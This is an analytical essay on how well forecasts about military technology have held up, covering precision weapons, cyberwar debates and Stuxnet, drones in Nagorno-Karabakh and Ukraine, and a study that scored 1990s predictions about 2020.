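The US Army spent about $18 billion on Future Combat Systems, a programme to build a new family of vehicles that relied on a network linking them to drones and ground sensors. Existing tanks weigh around 60 tons, which makes them hard to fly to a distant war, so the new vehicles were planned at about 20 tons. Their thinner armour was supposed to matter less because the crews would know where the enemy was and could shoot first. O'Hanlon had warned in the late 1990s that there were few signs that the contest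 between armour and anti-tank weapons would allow much lighter vehicles.

He was right. In Iraq and Afghanistan many attacks came from bombs buried in the road, which crews usually didn't detect before driving over them. The designers kept adding armour and weight, the estimated cost rose well above $100 billion, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009. The army kept parts of the programme, such as some of the sensors and radios. This forecast was wrong about what the technology could do, which is unusual among the predictions about precision weapons, because most of the hardware that people expected in 1992 arrived and worked.

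### Guided weapons in Ukraine

Krepinevich and others expected America's rivals to build their own reconnaissance-strike systems, but this took longer than many had thought. In 2011 CSBA reported Barry Watts's judgement that the United States was still the only country able to wage this kind of war on a large scale. That year *Weapons*, an essay on the spread of precision strike, predicted that other countries and armed groups would acquire the weapons and develop countermeasures, and that the American advantage would shrink. The war in Ukraine supports both predictions.

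Russia fired more than 1,000 guided missiles in the first month of its invasion in 2022 without paralysing Ukraine's government or its air defences. Guided weapons worked better against concentrated forces and supplies. That summer Ukraine began using American HIMARS launchers, whose guided rockets destroyed ammunition depots and damaged bridges well behind the front. Russia had to spread its depots out and move them back, which slowed deliveries to its guns. Ogarkov's officers had predicted that concentrated forces would face this danger.

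As Russian jamming improved, Ukraine's satellite-guided weapons became less accurate. The Excalibur, an American artillery shell that costs roughly $100,000, steers by satellite signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that about 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did after about six weeks of Russian adaptation. That drop raises the average number of shells needed per hit from 1.4 to about 17, and the cost per hit from about $140,000 to $1.7 million. Satellite-guided bombs also lost accuracy. Jamming had less effect on weapons that navigate by other means, such as comparing the ground below with a stored map. Engineers on both sides kept modifying their receivers and jammers.

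Mass still mattered. Both armies fired thousands of unguided shells a day, and both ran short of them. Small drones later did much of the accurate killing near the front, but in very large numbers. By the end of 2025 the war had lasted nearly four years, so Biddle's expectation that new weapons would not produce quick victories between armies of similar skill has held up well here.

### The air campaigns of 2025 and 2026

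The Air Force claimed that by the end of 2025 it would be able to find anything of consequence, but this did not hold true in Gaza, which is only about 25 miles long. Israel, with help from American drones, spent two years looking for the hostages Hamas had seized in October 2023. Soldiers rescued eight alive, and most of the others who survived came home through negotiated exchanges.

American aircraft and ships also hit more than 1,000 targets in Yemen between March and May 2025 to stop the Houthi movement from attacking shipping. The Houthis agreed not to attack American ships, but they kept firing at Israel, and in July they sank two merchant ships.

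Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 was much closer to what Krepinevich had described. In the first hours Israeli aircraft and agents killed many of Iran's senior commanders and damaged its air defences. Israel lost no crewed aircraft. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large guided bombs on two underground nuclear sites, and the fighting ended two days later. The war was short but did not settle the dispute that had caused it. International inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was, and American officials disagreed about whether the strikes had delayed the nuclear programme by months or years.

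On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. This was about as direct a strike at a country's "jugular" as possible. Iran's government chose his son to replace him and kept firing missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states. When the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April, the government was still in power and had stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

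## Has cyberattack become the decisive weapon it was forecast to be?

Armed forces use computer networks to find targets and guide weapons, and countries run their power stations and banks on computers. This gives their enemies something new to attack. Since the early 1990s, people have predicted that cyberattacks would decide wars or paralyse whole countries.

### From "cyberwar" to a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

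*Cyberwar Is Coming!* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1993) popularized the word "cyberwar". The two RAND researchers used it for any war that one side wins by knowing more than the other, a much broader idea than hacking. They predicted that in such wars "neither mass nor mobility will decide outcomes". Their model was the Mongol army of the thirteenth century, which usually beat larger forces because its riders kept commanders in daily contact even when they were hundreds of miles apart. They thought cyberwar might be to the twenty-first century what blitzkrieg had been to the twentieth.

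This was an outcome forecast, much like what Admiral Owens and the advocates of network-centric warfare said a few years later. It has the same problem, since mass still mattered a great deal in Ukraine. Arquilla and Ronfeldt did better with their second forecast, about what they called "netwar". They expected mostly non-violent conflicts over what a population knows or believes, fought with propaganda, subversion and break-ins to computer networks. Russia's theft and publication of Democratic Party emails during the 2016 American election fits that description closely.

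Others predicted sabotage on a national scale. In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told Congress that badly protected computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". The Pentagon took the danger seriously enough to set up a board on information warfare in January 1995 and to ask RAND for an exercise. RAND's *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* lists the resulting proposals, including a study of whether the country could build a minimal network that would let its forces deploy overseas during an attack. Few of the warnings had dates, but Arquilla imagined a "great cyberwar of 2002", and in Heise's *Be Prepared* he was asked how to avoid it. No such war happened that year.

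The most detailed scenario is in *Cyber War* (2010), by the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake. Within fifteen minutes, 157 American cities lose power, refineries burn, trains derail, aircraft collide and several thousand people die. Clarke and Knake wrote that several countries could already do this.

In October 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He said in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012) that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate city water supplies or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. His best evidence was Shamoon, a virus that had just disabled more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company. He was also asking Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, so he had a reason to emphasise the worst case. His warning was also mainly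 a capability forecast, but at his confirmation hearing a year earlier he had come close to a political forecast when he said there was a "strong likelihood" that the next Pearl Harbor could be a cyberattack.

Dunn Cavelty (2017) finds that people's view of the threat has changed little since the late 1990s. But the word "cyberwar" now covers almost any aggressive use of computers, so people can easily count a stolen database as evidence that cyberwar has arrived.

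### The case against cyberwar

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid objected to the term "cyber war" because he thought no cyberattack had passed all three of the tests for an act of war that he took from Clausewitz. The act has to be potentially lethal, it has to be a means of making the enemy do something, and it has to have a political purpose that the attacker at some point makes known. In 2007, floods of internet traffic blocked the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries on and off for about three weeks, but nobody died, and no government claimed the attack or made a demand. Rid classified such attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. His *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013) adds that code cannot hurt people directly, so an attacker who wants to kill has to take over a machine that can, such as a train or a chemical plant.

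In *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, Stone (2013) replied that Rid had not separated force, violence and lethality carefully enough. This is a good objection, since the American bombing of the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt would have been an act of war even if the factories had been empty. But the definition of war makes little difference to whether the forecasts were right. If hackers could make a government give up a province by switching off its electricity, the people who predicted cyberwar would have been right about what matters, whether or not we called it war.

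In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2013) makes this point against Rid, then argues that hackers could not do it. He complains that most writers on cyberwar list what an attacker could do without asking what the attacker would gain. Drivers could easily kill pedestrians crossing in front of them, but almost none do, because they have no reason to.

Gartzke points out that when a government threatens a cyberattack, its opponent will suspect a bluff unless the government proves that it can, say, disable military radios. But the proof shows the opponent which weakness to fix. He calls such cyberattacks "use and lose" capabilities and contrasts them with stealth aircraft, which the United States could reveal in the 1990s without making them much easier to shoot down. A government making a threat must also identify itself, because nobody can give in to an anonymous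 attacker.

If the government attacks instead of threatening, most of the damage is temporary, because engineers restart the power grid and reopen the airports. Gartzke compares this to a Pearl Harbor attack in which Japanese bombs disabled ships for only a few days or weeks. Japan would have brought the United States into the war and gained almost nothing, unless it was ready to invade the American mainland while the fleet was out of action. He concludes that a cyberattack is of much use only to a country whose armed forces can exploit the confusion. He therefore made the unusual prediction that cyberwar would mainly help strong states against weak ones.

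A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (edited by Perkovich and Levite, 2017) argues that a digital Pearl Harbor makes sense and is possible. Gartzke's reasoning is partly compatible with this view. Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor was disastrous, but its leaders made it because they hoped a temporary advantage would be enough to seize Southeast Asia's oil and negotiate. Panetta's worst case also combined cyberattacks with a physical attack.

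### How much work Stuxnet took

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and it is generally attributed to the United States and Israel. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant's control system had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the worm in, probably on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. It then spread through flaws in Windows and in Siemens software until it reached the small industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges. It wore the centrifuges out by changing their speed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

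Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Obama administration officials estimated that the operation delayed Iran's programme by eighteen months to two years. Losing 11% of the machines for a whole year would set production back by only about six weeks, so most of an eighteen-month delay would have to come from something else, such as engineers hunting for faults they could not explain. Some outside analysts thought the operation had almost no effect, since Iran's output of enriched uranium grew during 2010.

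*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Jon Lindsay, 2013) uses the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme to argue against the popular view that cyberattack is a cheap weapon for the weak. Lindsay developed the argument in *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), an exchange with Lucas Kello, who believed that a revolution was under way. The Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against the nuclear programme. Not all of that went on Stuxnet, but the figure leaves out what the American and Israeli intelligence agencies had already spent on people and equipment. The attackers spent years on planning and reconnaissance, even though the plant still used default passwords. Because the operation depended on nobody noticing it, they also chose to wear the centrifuges out slowly when they might have wrecked them all at once. A Belfer Center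 policy brief likewise estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders.

Ralph Langner, the German engineer who worked out what Stuxnet was for, argues instead in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) that copycats would not need a state's backing. He reasons that most of the expense of Stuxnet went on reaching one well-guarded site undetected. His argument is reasonable, but few copycats have appeared. Later attacks that cut off power or damaged machinery, such as one that started a fire at an Iranian steelworks in 2022, mostly came from states or from groups that probably had a state's help.

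Kello and Lindsay also disagreed about the history of the torpedo boat. Kello wrote that British commanders in 1914 failed to grasp that it had made their great surface fleet obsolete. Lindsay answered that the torpedo boat itself had become obsolete, because navies had added searchlights, small quick-firing guns and thicker armour. Lindsay was right about torpedo boats, although submarines later used the torpedo more effectively.

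Kello's best reply was to sceptics who asked where all the catastrophic cyberattacks were. He asked in return, "Where are all the nuclear attacks?" His point was that governments might be holding back because the weapons are so dangerous. In 2014 this was hard to rule out. Testing it would take a major war in which at least one side had little reason to hold back.

### Ukraine before 2022

Ukraine has been the main testing ground for cyberattack since Russia seized Crimea in 2014. These were some of the largest attacks on it:

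| Attack | Immediate effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Regional power companies, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost electricity | Up to six hours |
| Kyiv's electricity supply, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city lost power | Just over an hour |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Wiped computers across Ukraine and in many other countries | The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days |
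| Viasat satellite modems, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working | Weeks for new modems, but Ukraine had substitutes within days |
| Kyivstar mobile network, December 2023 | About 24 million customers lost service | About eight days |

NotPetya was the most expensive cyberattack. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to the networks of many multinational companies that did business in Ukraine. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Maersk alone lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall 45,000 computers. Yet the attack did not move the front line in eastern Ukraine or win Russia any concessions.

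Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, tested whether smaller attacks affected the fighting. They collected records of about 1,800 cyberattacks by the two sides, most of them minor, and more than 26,000 acts of violence between 2014 and early 2016. In their statistical model, each day's level of each activity could depend on the levels of all the others in the days before. If cyberattacks helped on the battlefield or provoked the enemy, fighting should have changed soon after them. Shelling and assaults by one side did predict shelling and assaults by the other. But cyberattacks had little or no effect on either side's fighting, and the hackers had difficulty reacting to events on the ground. Data from Syria gave similar results.

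This is the best statistical evidence on the question, but it has limits. Most of the attacks blocked or defaced websites, so they were unlikely to affect the fighting. Secret operations are missing from public data, and a model of daily events can't detect an advantage that builds up over months. The study is good evidence that routine hacking doesn't matter much in battle, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a large, carefully prepared attack at the start of an invasion.

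### What Russia's invasion showed

Russia launched a cyberattack on 24 February 2022, about an hour before its troops crossed the border into Ukraine. Hackers entered the management network of Viasat, an American satellite company whose service the Ukrainian armed forces used, and sent commands that overwrote the memory of customers' modems. The attack also cut off remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Around the same time, Russia released several programs that erased data on Ukrainian government and business computers. According to The Star's *Cyber warfare rife in Ukraine, but impact stays in shadows* (2022), Western governments had feared a "tsunami" of attacks that would cripple Ukraine's military command and infrastructure.

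A senior Ukrainian official at first called the Viasat attack a huge loss of communications, then explained that the army had mainly used the satellites as a backup. In a 2022 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman found that cyberattacks may have contributed modestly to the initial invasion and did negligible damage afterwards. Ordinary radio jamming gave Russian troops an advantage in the battle for Kyiv. The loss of the Viasat modems may plausibly have made Ukrainian communications at the front even worse, but this is unconfirmed. SpaceX delivered its first Starlink satellite terminals within days, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

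In April 2022 Russian hackers tried to black out a region of about two million people, but Ukrainian and foreign engineers stopped them. But in the spring of 2024 Russian missiles and drones knocked out about nine gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, equal to half of the country's peak demand the previous winter. Unlike a hacked computer, a burnt-out power station can't be restored from a backup. Anticoruptie.md's *Cyber Aspects of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict* cites a CyberPeace Institute count of more than 650 pro-Russian attacks up to mid-2025, none of them decisive.

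Good defence explains part of this. Ukraine had eight years of practice, changed its law a week before the invasion so that it could move government data to servers abroad, and had help from Microsoft and other companies. Warnings in the previous decade encouraged some of that preparation, so they were partly self-defeating. But people who predicted that cyberattack would be decisive should have expected defenders to prepare.

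The war in Ukraine provides better evidence on Kello's question than anything available in 2014. Russia was already bombing power stations and hospitals, so it's hard to believe that it spared Ukraine a devastating cyberattack out of restraint. It may well have been more careful with NATO countries, which could have retaliated.

The invasion was also close to an ideal test of Gartzke's argument. A strong state attacked a weaker neighbour, with an army at the border to exploit any confusion from cyberattacks. Gartzke thought cyberattack would be most useful in such a case, but it helped only a little. The United States may have done better in January 2026, when its forces flew into Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said that American "expertise" had turned off most of the city's lights, and the Pentagon credited Cyber Command with helping to clear a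 path for the aircraft. Outsiders can't tell how much of the blackout was caused by hacking and how much by bombing, but a short power cut just before a raid is the kind of temporary damage Gartzke thought useful.

### What the sceptics underestimated

Rid and Lindsay were right about the kinds of activity that would flourish. Lindsay wrote in 2014 that cyberattack is more useful for espionage, blockade, piracy and protest than for war. But the sceptics gave little idea of how large these would become. Gartzke called cyberattacks on powerful states "at most a nuisance", which is a poor description of what followed:

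- In 2015 the American government found that hackers, probably Chinese, had stolen the personal records of about 22 million people, including the background checks of officials with access to secrets.
- In 2021 criminals encrypted the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for almost a week and paid a ransom of $4.4 million.
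- In 2024 an attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals forced them to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. A hospital trust later found that the long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death.
- In February 2025 North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in a single theft.

Some defence analysts missed this as well, including O'Hanlon, who in 2000 failed to anticipate how vulnerable the armed forces' own computers would become.

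Kello was more accurate in arguing that the new harms would fall between war and peace, and that criminals and activists would matter as much as governments. He also feared that such people could start a crisis that governments could not control, because Estonian officials had considered asking for NATO's collective defence over cyberattacks in 2007. No such crisis has happened. Albania broke off relations with Iran over a cyberattack in 2022, but no cyberattack is known to have started a war.

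One important forecast remains untested. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese government hackers had been inside the networks of some energy, water and transport companies for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis, presumably one over Taiwan. Ukraine's experience suggests that engineers would restore most services fairly quickly, though the United States has had much less practice at working through such attacks. Even a delay of a week or two could matter a lot if China were trying to land an army before American forces arrived.

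### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first sixteen days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, 2026). It isn't clear how many of the October breaches involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

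This clearly changes the conclusion about crime and cost. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. But many organisations don't follow good practice, and they could often escape the consequences while skilled attackers were scarce.

The effect on war is less clear. AI agents weaken Lindsay's argument most, because it relied on the cost of expert labour, and they can now do much of the work of finding flaws and writing code. But they can't do everything Stuxnet required, which included learning how Natanz was laid out and getting the worm inside. Cheaper attacks also weaken Gartzke's point about threats. A government that proves it has a secret way into a power grid loses that way in, but if it has fifty, it can use one as a demonstration and keep the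 rest.

Repeated attacks could also make temporary damage last. The Allies kept the Leuna oil plant at 9% of capacity by bombing it 22 times, and an attacker who could shut down a grid every week might do something similar. However, a software company can fix a flaw for all its customers, whereas the Germans could not make Leuna bombproof between raids. Defenders have AI agents too. Nobody has yet kept a country's electricity off for weeks with software alone. The campaigns reported up to early December 2026 had cost companies and public bodies a great deal of money and made a lot of work for them, but none was known to have changed the course of a war.

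## Have drones changed war as much as was forecast?

The United States began firing missiles from unmanned aircraft in 2001, and for most of the next twenty years armed drones looked like a tool for rich countries hunting insurgents. In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan used them against an army with tanks and artillery. It was fighting Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan that Armenians had controlled since the 1990s. Azerbaijan won in 44 days and published many videos of its drone strikes.

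### The forecasts after Nagorno-Karabakh

Agnès Callamard and James Rogers wrote that drones would soon "help decide the fate of nations". A German military research institute concluded that the German army would have had little chance against an opponent with drones like Azerbaijan's. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama expected drones to change the nature of land power, and other commentators once again declared the end of the tank.

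In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues responded to three main claims in such forecasts: that drones would favour attackers because air defences struggle to detect them, that their low price would help weak states against strong ones, and that they would make close combat unnecessary.

They reply that since the 1960s, radars and missiles have become so good that an aircraft the enemy can see is likely to be hit, and so is a radar that gives away its position. Each side therefore has to find the other without being found. This applies to drones too, which can fly freely only if the enemy's air defences are old, poorly connected or badly run, or if other units have blinded those defences first.

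Armenia's air defences fitted this description. Most were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and they shared little data with each other. Azerbaijan converted old An-2 light aircraft to fly by remote control and sent them over as bait. Armenian radars revealed their positions when they tracked the aircraft, and Azerbaijan then attacked the radars with missiles and explosive drones. It destroyed about sixty air defence systems early in the war and lost only two of its Turkish TB2 drones. Armenia later brought in better missiles and jammers, which worked, but there were too few of them and they arrived too late. In Libya and Syria, defenders had shot down some of the same types of drone.

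The war also gives little support to the other two claims. Armenia and Azerbaijan spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending more than three times as much and had Turkish help, so its drones helped the stronger side. In the most important battle, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and up cliffs to the town of Shusha, then fought some 2,000 Armenian troops at close range. Fog kept the drones from attacking Armenian armour. Armenia gave in after the town fell.

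This is convincing evidence that drones did not win the war alone, but weaker evidence against a revolution in military affairs (RMA), since Germany's tanks did not win alone in 1940 either.

### Small drones in Ukraine

Calcara and colleagues studied only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, and were largely right about them. Ukraine's TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but mostly disappeared from the front once Russia had organised its air defences. That July, *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022), by four of the same researchers, warned that the hype about such drones ignored their vulnerability. But the original study had also urged caution about shifting to cheap, small weapons, which it had not examined, and that advice has turned out to be poor.

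Many of the drones now used in Ukraine weigh only a few kilograms. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show its camera feed and flies it into the target, where it explodes. Many FPV drones cost less than $1,000. They spread in 2023 and 2024, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells, although a deputy commander of a Ukrainian drone battalion told the German broadcaster DW that their low price and efficiency mattered more than the shortage. Ukrainian officials said Ukraine made over a million FPV drones in 2024, and both sides were aiming for three or four million in 2025. The Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026) reports that the state procurement agency ordered 300% more drones in 2026 than the year before.

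The best-documented estimate of the casualties drones cause comes from Ukraine's Defence Ministry and General Staff. According to the figures in Rushton's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026), drones caused 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian deaths and serious injuries in September 2026, or 71%. The ministry says it has every drone hit on video. However, units have a reason to exaggerate, because they earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment. The total for all weapons is also only an estimate of enemy losses.

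Other estimates are higher. A Ukrainian corps commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* attributes 70 to 80% of the damage on both sides in his sector to drones and under 30% to artillery. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cites unattributed estimates that drones cause over 90% of Russian casualties. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones make 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026), but many strikes hurt nobody. The safest figure is about 70% of casualties, which the chairman of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee was already giving in early 2025.

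Drones have also made movement dangerous far behind the front. The battalion officer told DW that a tank could wait three kilometres from the front line at the start of the war, but from 2024 had to stay 10 to 15 kilometres back. By the summer of 2026, the corps commander put the depth of the "kill zone" at 20 to 25 kilometres on each side and expected it to reach 30 by the end of the year. An infantry fighting vehicle could once bring 20 or 30 soldiers close to Ukrainian positions. Russian soldiers now go forward in twos and threes, often in weather that grounds drones, and Euromaidan Press estimates that 60 to 70% of them die before they reach Ukrainian lines.

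A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September 2026 that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Drones have taken over many of the tank's tasks on both sides. This evidence is much worse for the tank than what Lee reviewed in 2022. People who announced the end of the tank in 2020 were too early, but they were closer to being right about assaults than those who announced it in 1973.

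### Jammers, glass fibre, nets and interceptors

An FPV drone normally sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio, so a jammer that drowns out those signals can make it crash. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month. Its researchers Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was a major cause, though technical faults, weather and pilots' mistakes also contributed.

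Such failure rates matter less for a cheap weapon. If 70% of drones fail and each costs $500, a hit costs about $1,700. That is roughly a thousandth of what a hit with the Excalibur guided shell cost after Russia learned to jam it. The drone's actual advantage is somewhat smaller, because an armoured vehicle often survives several hits from small drones.

In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones connected to their pilots by a very thin glass fibre that unwinds from a spool in flight. Ukraine soon did the same. Jammers can't interrupt the signal, but the spool adds weight and the fibre can snag or break. Some newer drones avoid these problems by steering themselves through the last part of the flight.

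Both armies have also hung nets over their supply roads. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, compares the netted roads to tunnels. A special Russian unit, Rubikon, hunts Ukrainian drone pilots.

Long-range drones have been through a similar cycle. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, propeller-driven drones of Iranian design. Ukraine doesn't have enough missiles to shoot down everything Russia fires, so it built small interceptor drones that chase and destroy the Shaheds. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered Shaheds. According to Fenbert (2026), Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December 2026 that his forces were shooting down 80% of the jet-powered drones, but he called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

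Losses far below 20% a raid would have ruined the Allied bomber forces of 1943, but attack drones like these are not meant to come back. If 80% are lost, Russia must send five for each one that arrives, which is expensive but possible if each drone is cheap enough.

### Are these the trenches of 1916 or something new?

Biddle, who had disputed that the Gulf War showed a revolution in warfare, argued in a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs* that the war in Ukraine looked much like earlier ones. Tank losses were proportionally no heavier than in the Second World War. Attacks had succeeded against thin or badly prepared defences and failed against deep ones, as they had in both world wars. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) summarises a similar finding by the defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn, who called drones in Ukraine an evolution in warfare.

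Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argued in the same magazine in 2024 that war had entered an age of "precise mass". Armies used to choose between a few expensive guided weapons and many cheap, inaccurate ones. Commercial electronics and better software now let even fairly poor states and armed groups field thousands of cheap, accurate weapons.

Biddle and Horowitz can both be right because they mostly measure different things. Biddle looks at who gains ground and what share of their forces they lose, while Horowitz looks at what an army can hit, from how far away and at what price. Naked Capitalism's *Cult of the Drone* (2024) made a similar distinction, arguing that drones affected tactics most and that analysts often confused this with an effect on the war as a whole.

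The movement of the front supports Biddle. CSIS calculates that Russia's main recent offensives advanced by 50 to 90 metres a day, about the pace of the Battle of the Somme in 1916. In the opening phases of 2022, troops had moved 3,000 to more than 7,000 metres a day. Drapatyi says that Russia took about 1,700 square kilometres in 2026, or 0.3% of Ukraine, while Russia claims 6,500 (Vivdych reports both figures). Sources sometimes disagree even on which side gained ground. For November, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres, according to Smart and Pfarrer (2026), while Kostenko (2026) reported a net loss of 88.

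It is harder to say how much of this is due to drones. The front had largely stopped moving by the end of 2022, before FPV drones were common, and minefields and artillery did much to stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023. Drones caused about 70% of casualties in both early 2025 and September 2026. Russian forces seized 481 square kilometres in June 2025 but only 30 in June 2026, according to Euromaidan Press, and a share that stayed about the same can't explain that slowdown by itself. Russia had also begun losing soldiers faster than it recruited them, and in early 2026 SpaceX limited Russia's access to Starlink satellite internet.

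Drones may still be affecting the outcome by changing which army wears out first. CSIS estimates that Russia suffered two or three casualties for each Ukrainian one during most of the war, but nearly eight in the first half of 2026, and it attributes much of the increase to drones. A ratio like that could decide a long war between a large country and a smaller one. The estimate is uncertain, though, because both governments have strong reasons to hide their losses.

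Biddle's theory implies that a skilled army could still break through by combining dispersal, cover and well-coordinated fire. Those who think drones have fundamentally changed war think that no army can now gather enough troops near the front without losing them. Ukraine's most successful counterattack of early 2026 advanced about 12 kilometres in four months, no faster than Russia's best offensive, so Russian incompetence can't fully explain the slow advances. But neither side controls the air, and armies may still learn to break through, as those of the First World War learned to break trench lines after more than three years.

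So far in the war in Ukraine, drones have mostly helped defenders, contrary to the forecast that they would favour attackers. The forecast that they would help the weaker side has been more accurate, because they have let Ukraine make up for some of its shortage of shells and soldiers. Close combat has become rarer, but both armies still need infantry to take and hold ground.

### One forecast from 2020

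In 2020 a forecaster who claimed no official expertise posted an online list of technologies they expected to matter in a conventional war in about 2040, and later added notes on which had appeared. That date is fourteen years away, so the predictions counted as misses below could still come true.

| Forecast for about 2040 | Situation in late 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Armies use huge numbers of explosive drones, costing about $10,000 each | Russia and Ukraine make millions, many for under $1,000 | Right, and much sooner |
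| Swarms of a thousand drones overrun almost everything in their path | Pilots fly most small drones individually, and drones have slowed attackers down | Has not happened |
| Ordinary trucks carry drones into battle | Ukraine launched drones from trucks at Russian air bases in June 2025 | Right |
| Tanks, and maybe artillery, become obsolete | Tanks seldom join assaults, but artillery still does up to 30% of the damage | Partly right |
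| Drone submarines blockade coasts | Explosive drone boats drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet into hiding | Close |
| Self-aiming rifles paralyse enemy infantry | Some armies have computerised sights, used largely against drones | Has not happened |
| Steerable balloons drop guided bombs, and giant rockets land troops | No army has done either in a war | Has not happened |

The post also described a scenario in which an enemy hung nets against drones and engineers quickly printed parts to cut through them. Russia and Ukraine now use both nets and 3D-printed drone parts.

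This is a good record for six years, and better than that of a reader who replied that war would change even less between 2020 and 2040 than it had since 2000. However, the author's notes mostly record successes, so they are not a neutral assessment. For example, the author cites the remote-controlled gun that killed an Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020 as a sign that self-aiming weapons had arrived.

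The author did well to start from prices. A thousand drones at $10,000 each would cost about as much as one tank, so it was reasonable to expect armies to buy them. The forecast of unstoppable swarms was less accurate, partly because the list was meant to show the value of a twenty-year technological lead and therefore often assumed that only one side had the new weapons. In Ukraine each side has usually copied the other's drones within months, so the war there has not tested the post's main claim that a twenty-year lead would give an extremely large advantage.

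## How accurate are military technology forecasts when someone scores them?

Unlike the author of the 2020 list, a few researchers have graded every forecast in a large set, including the failures. The share they judged correct ranges from 14% to about 80%, and much of that range comes from differences in what they counted as correct.

### Eighty-one predictions about 2020

The main study of military forecasts comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, where one of its authors was chief scientist and the other was director. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched for works of the 1990s that predicted the military technology of 2020. They dropped works with no clear date or too little technical detail, including Krepinevich's study of 1992, and kept five sources:

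- O'Hanlon's book *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare*, published in 2000 (33 statements)
- a 1996 article in the magazine *US News & World Report* (20)
- a 1996 report by Michael Vickers for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (16)
- papers from the Army After Next, a US Army project of the mid-1990s (14)
- *The War in 2020*, a 1991 novel by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer (12)

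Some of these 95 statements overlapped, and merging them left 81. The study excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air systems, strategic questions, and anything too vague to grade. It reworded the rest as short assertions, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

Ten senior civilian scientists working for the US Army graded the statements independently, skipping those outside their expertise. Each statement received between 4 and 10 grades, for a total of 637. A grade of 0 meant not true at all and 1 meant entirely true, with partial credit in between. For example, of the eight scientists who graded the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six gave it 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing answer rather than an average, giving extra weight to the graders who knew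 the field best and to clear published evidence.

The average score was 0.76, but it varied a lot by type of technology:

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of the shooter's sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
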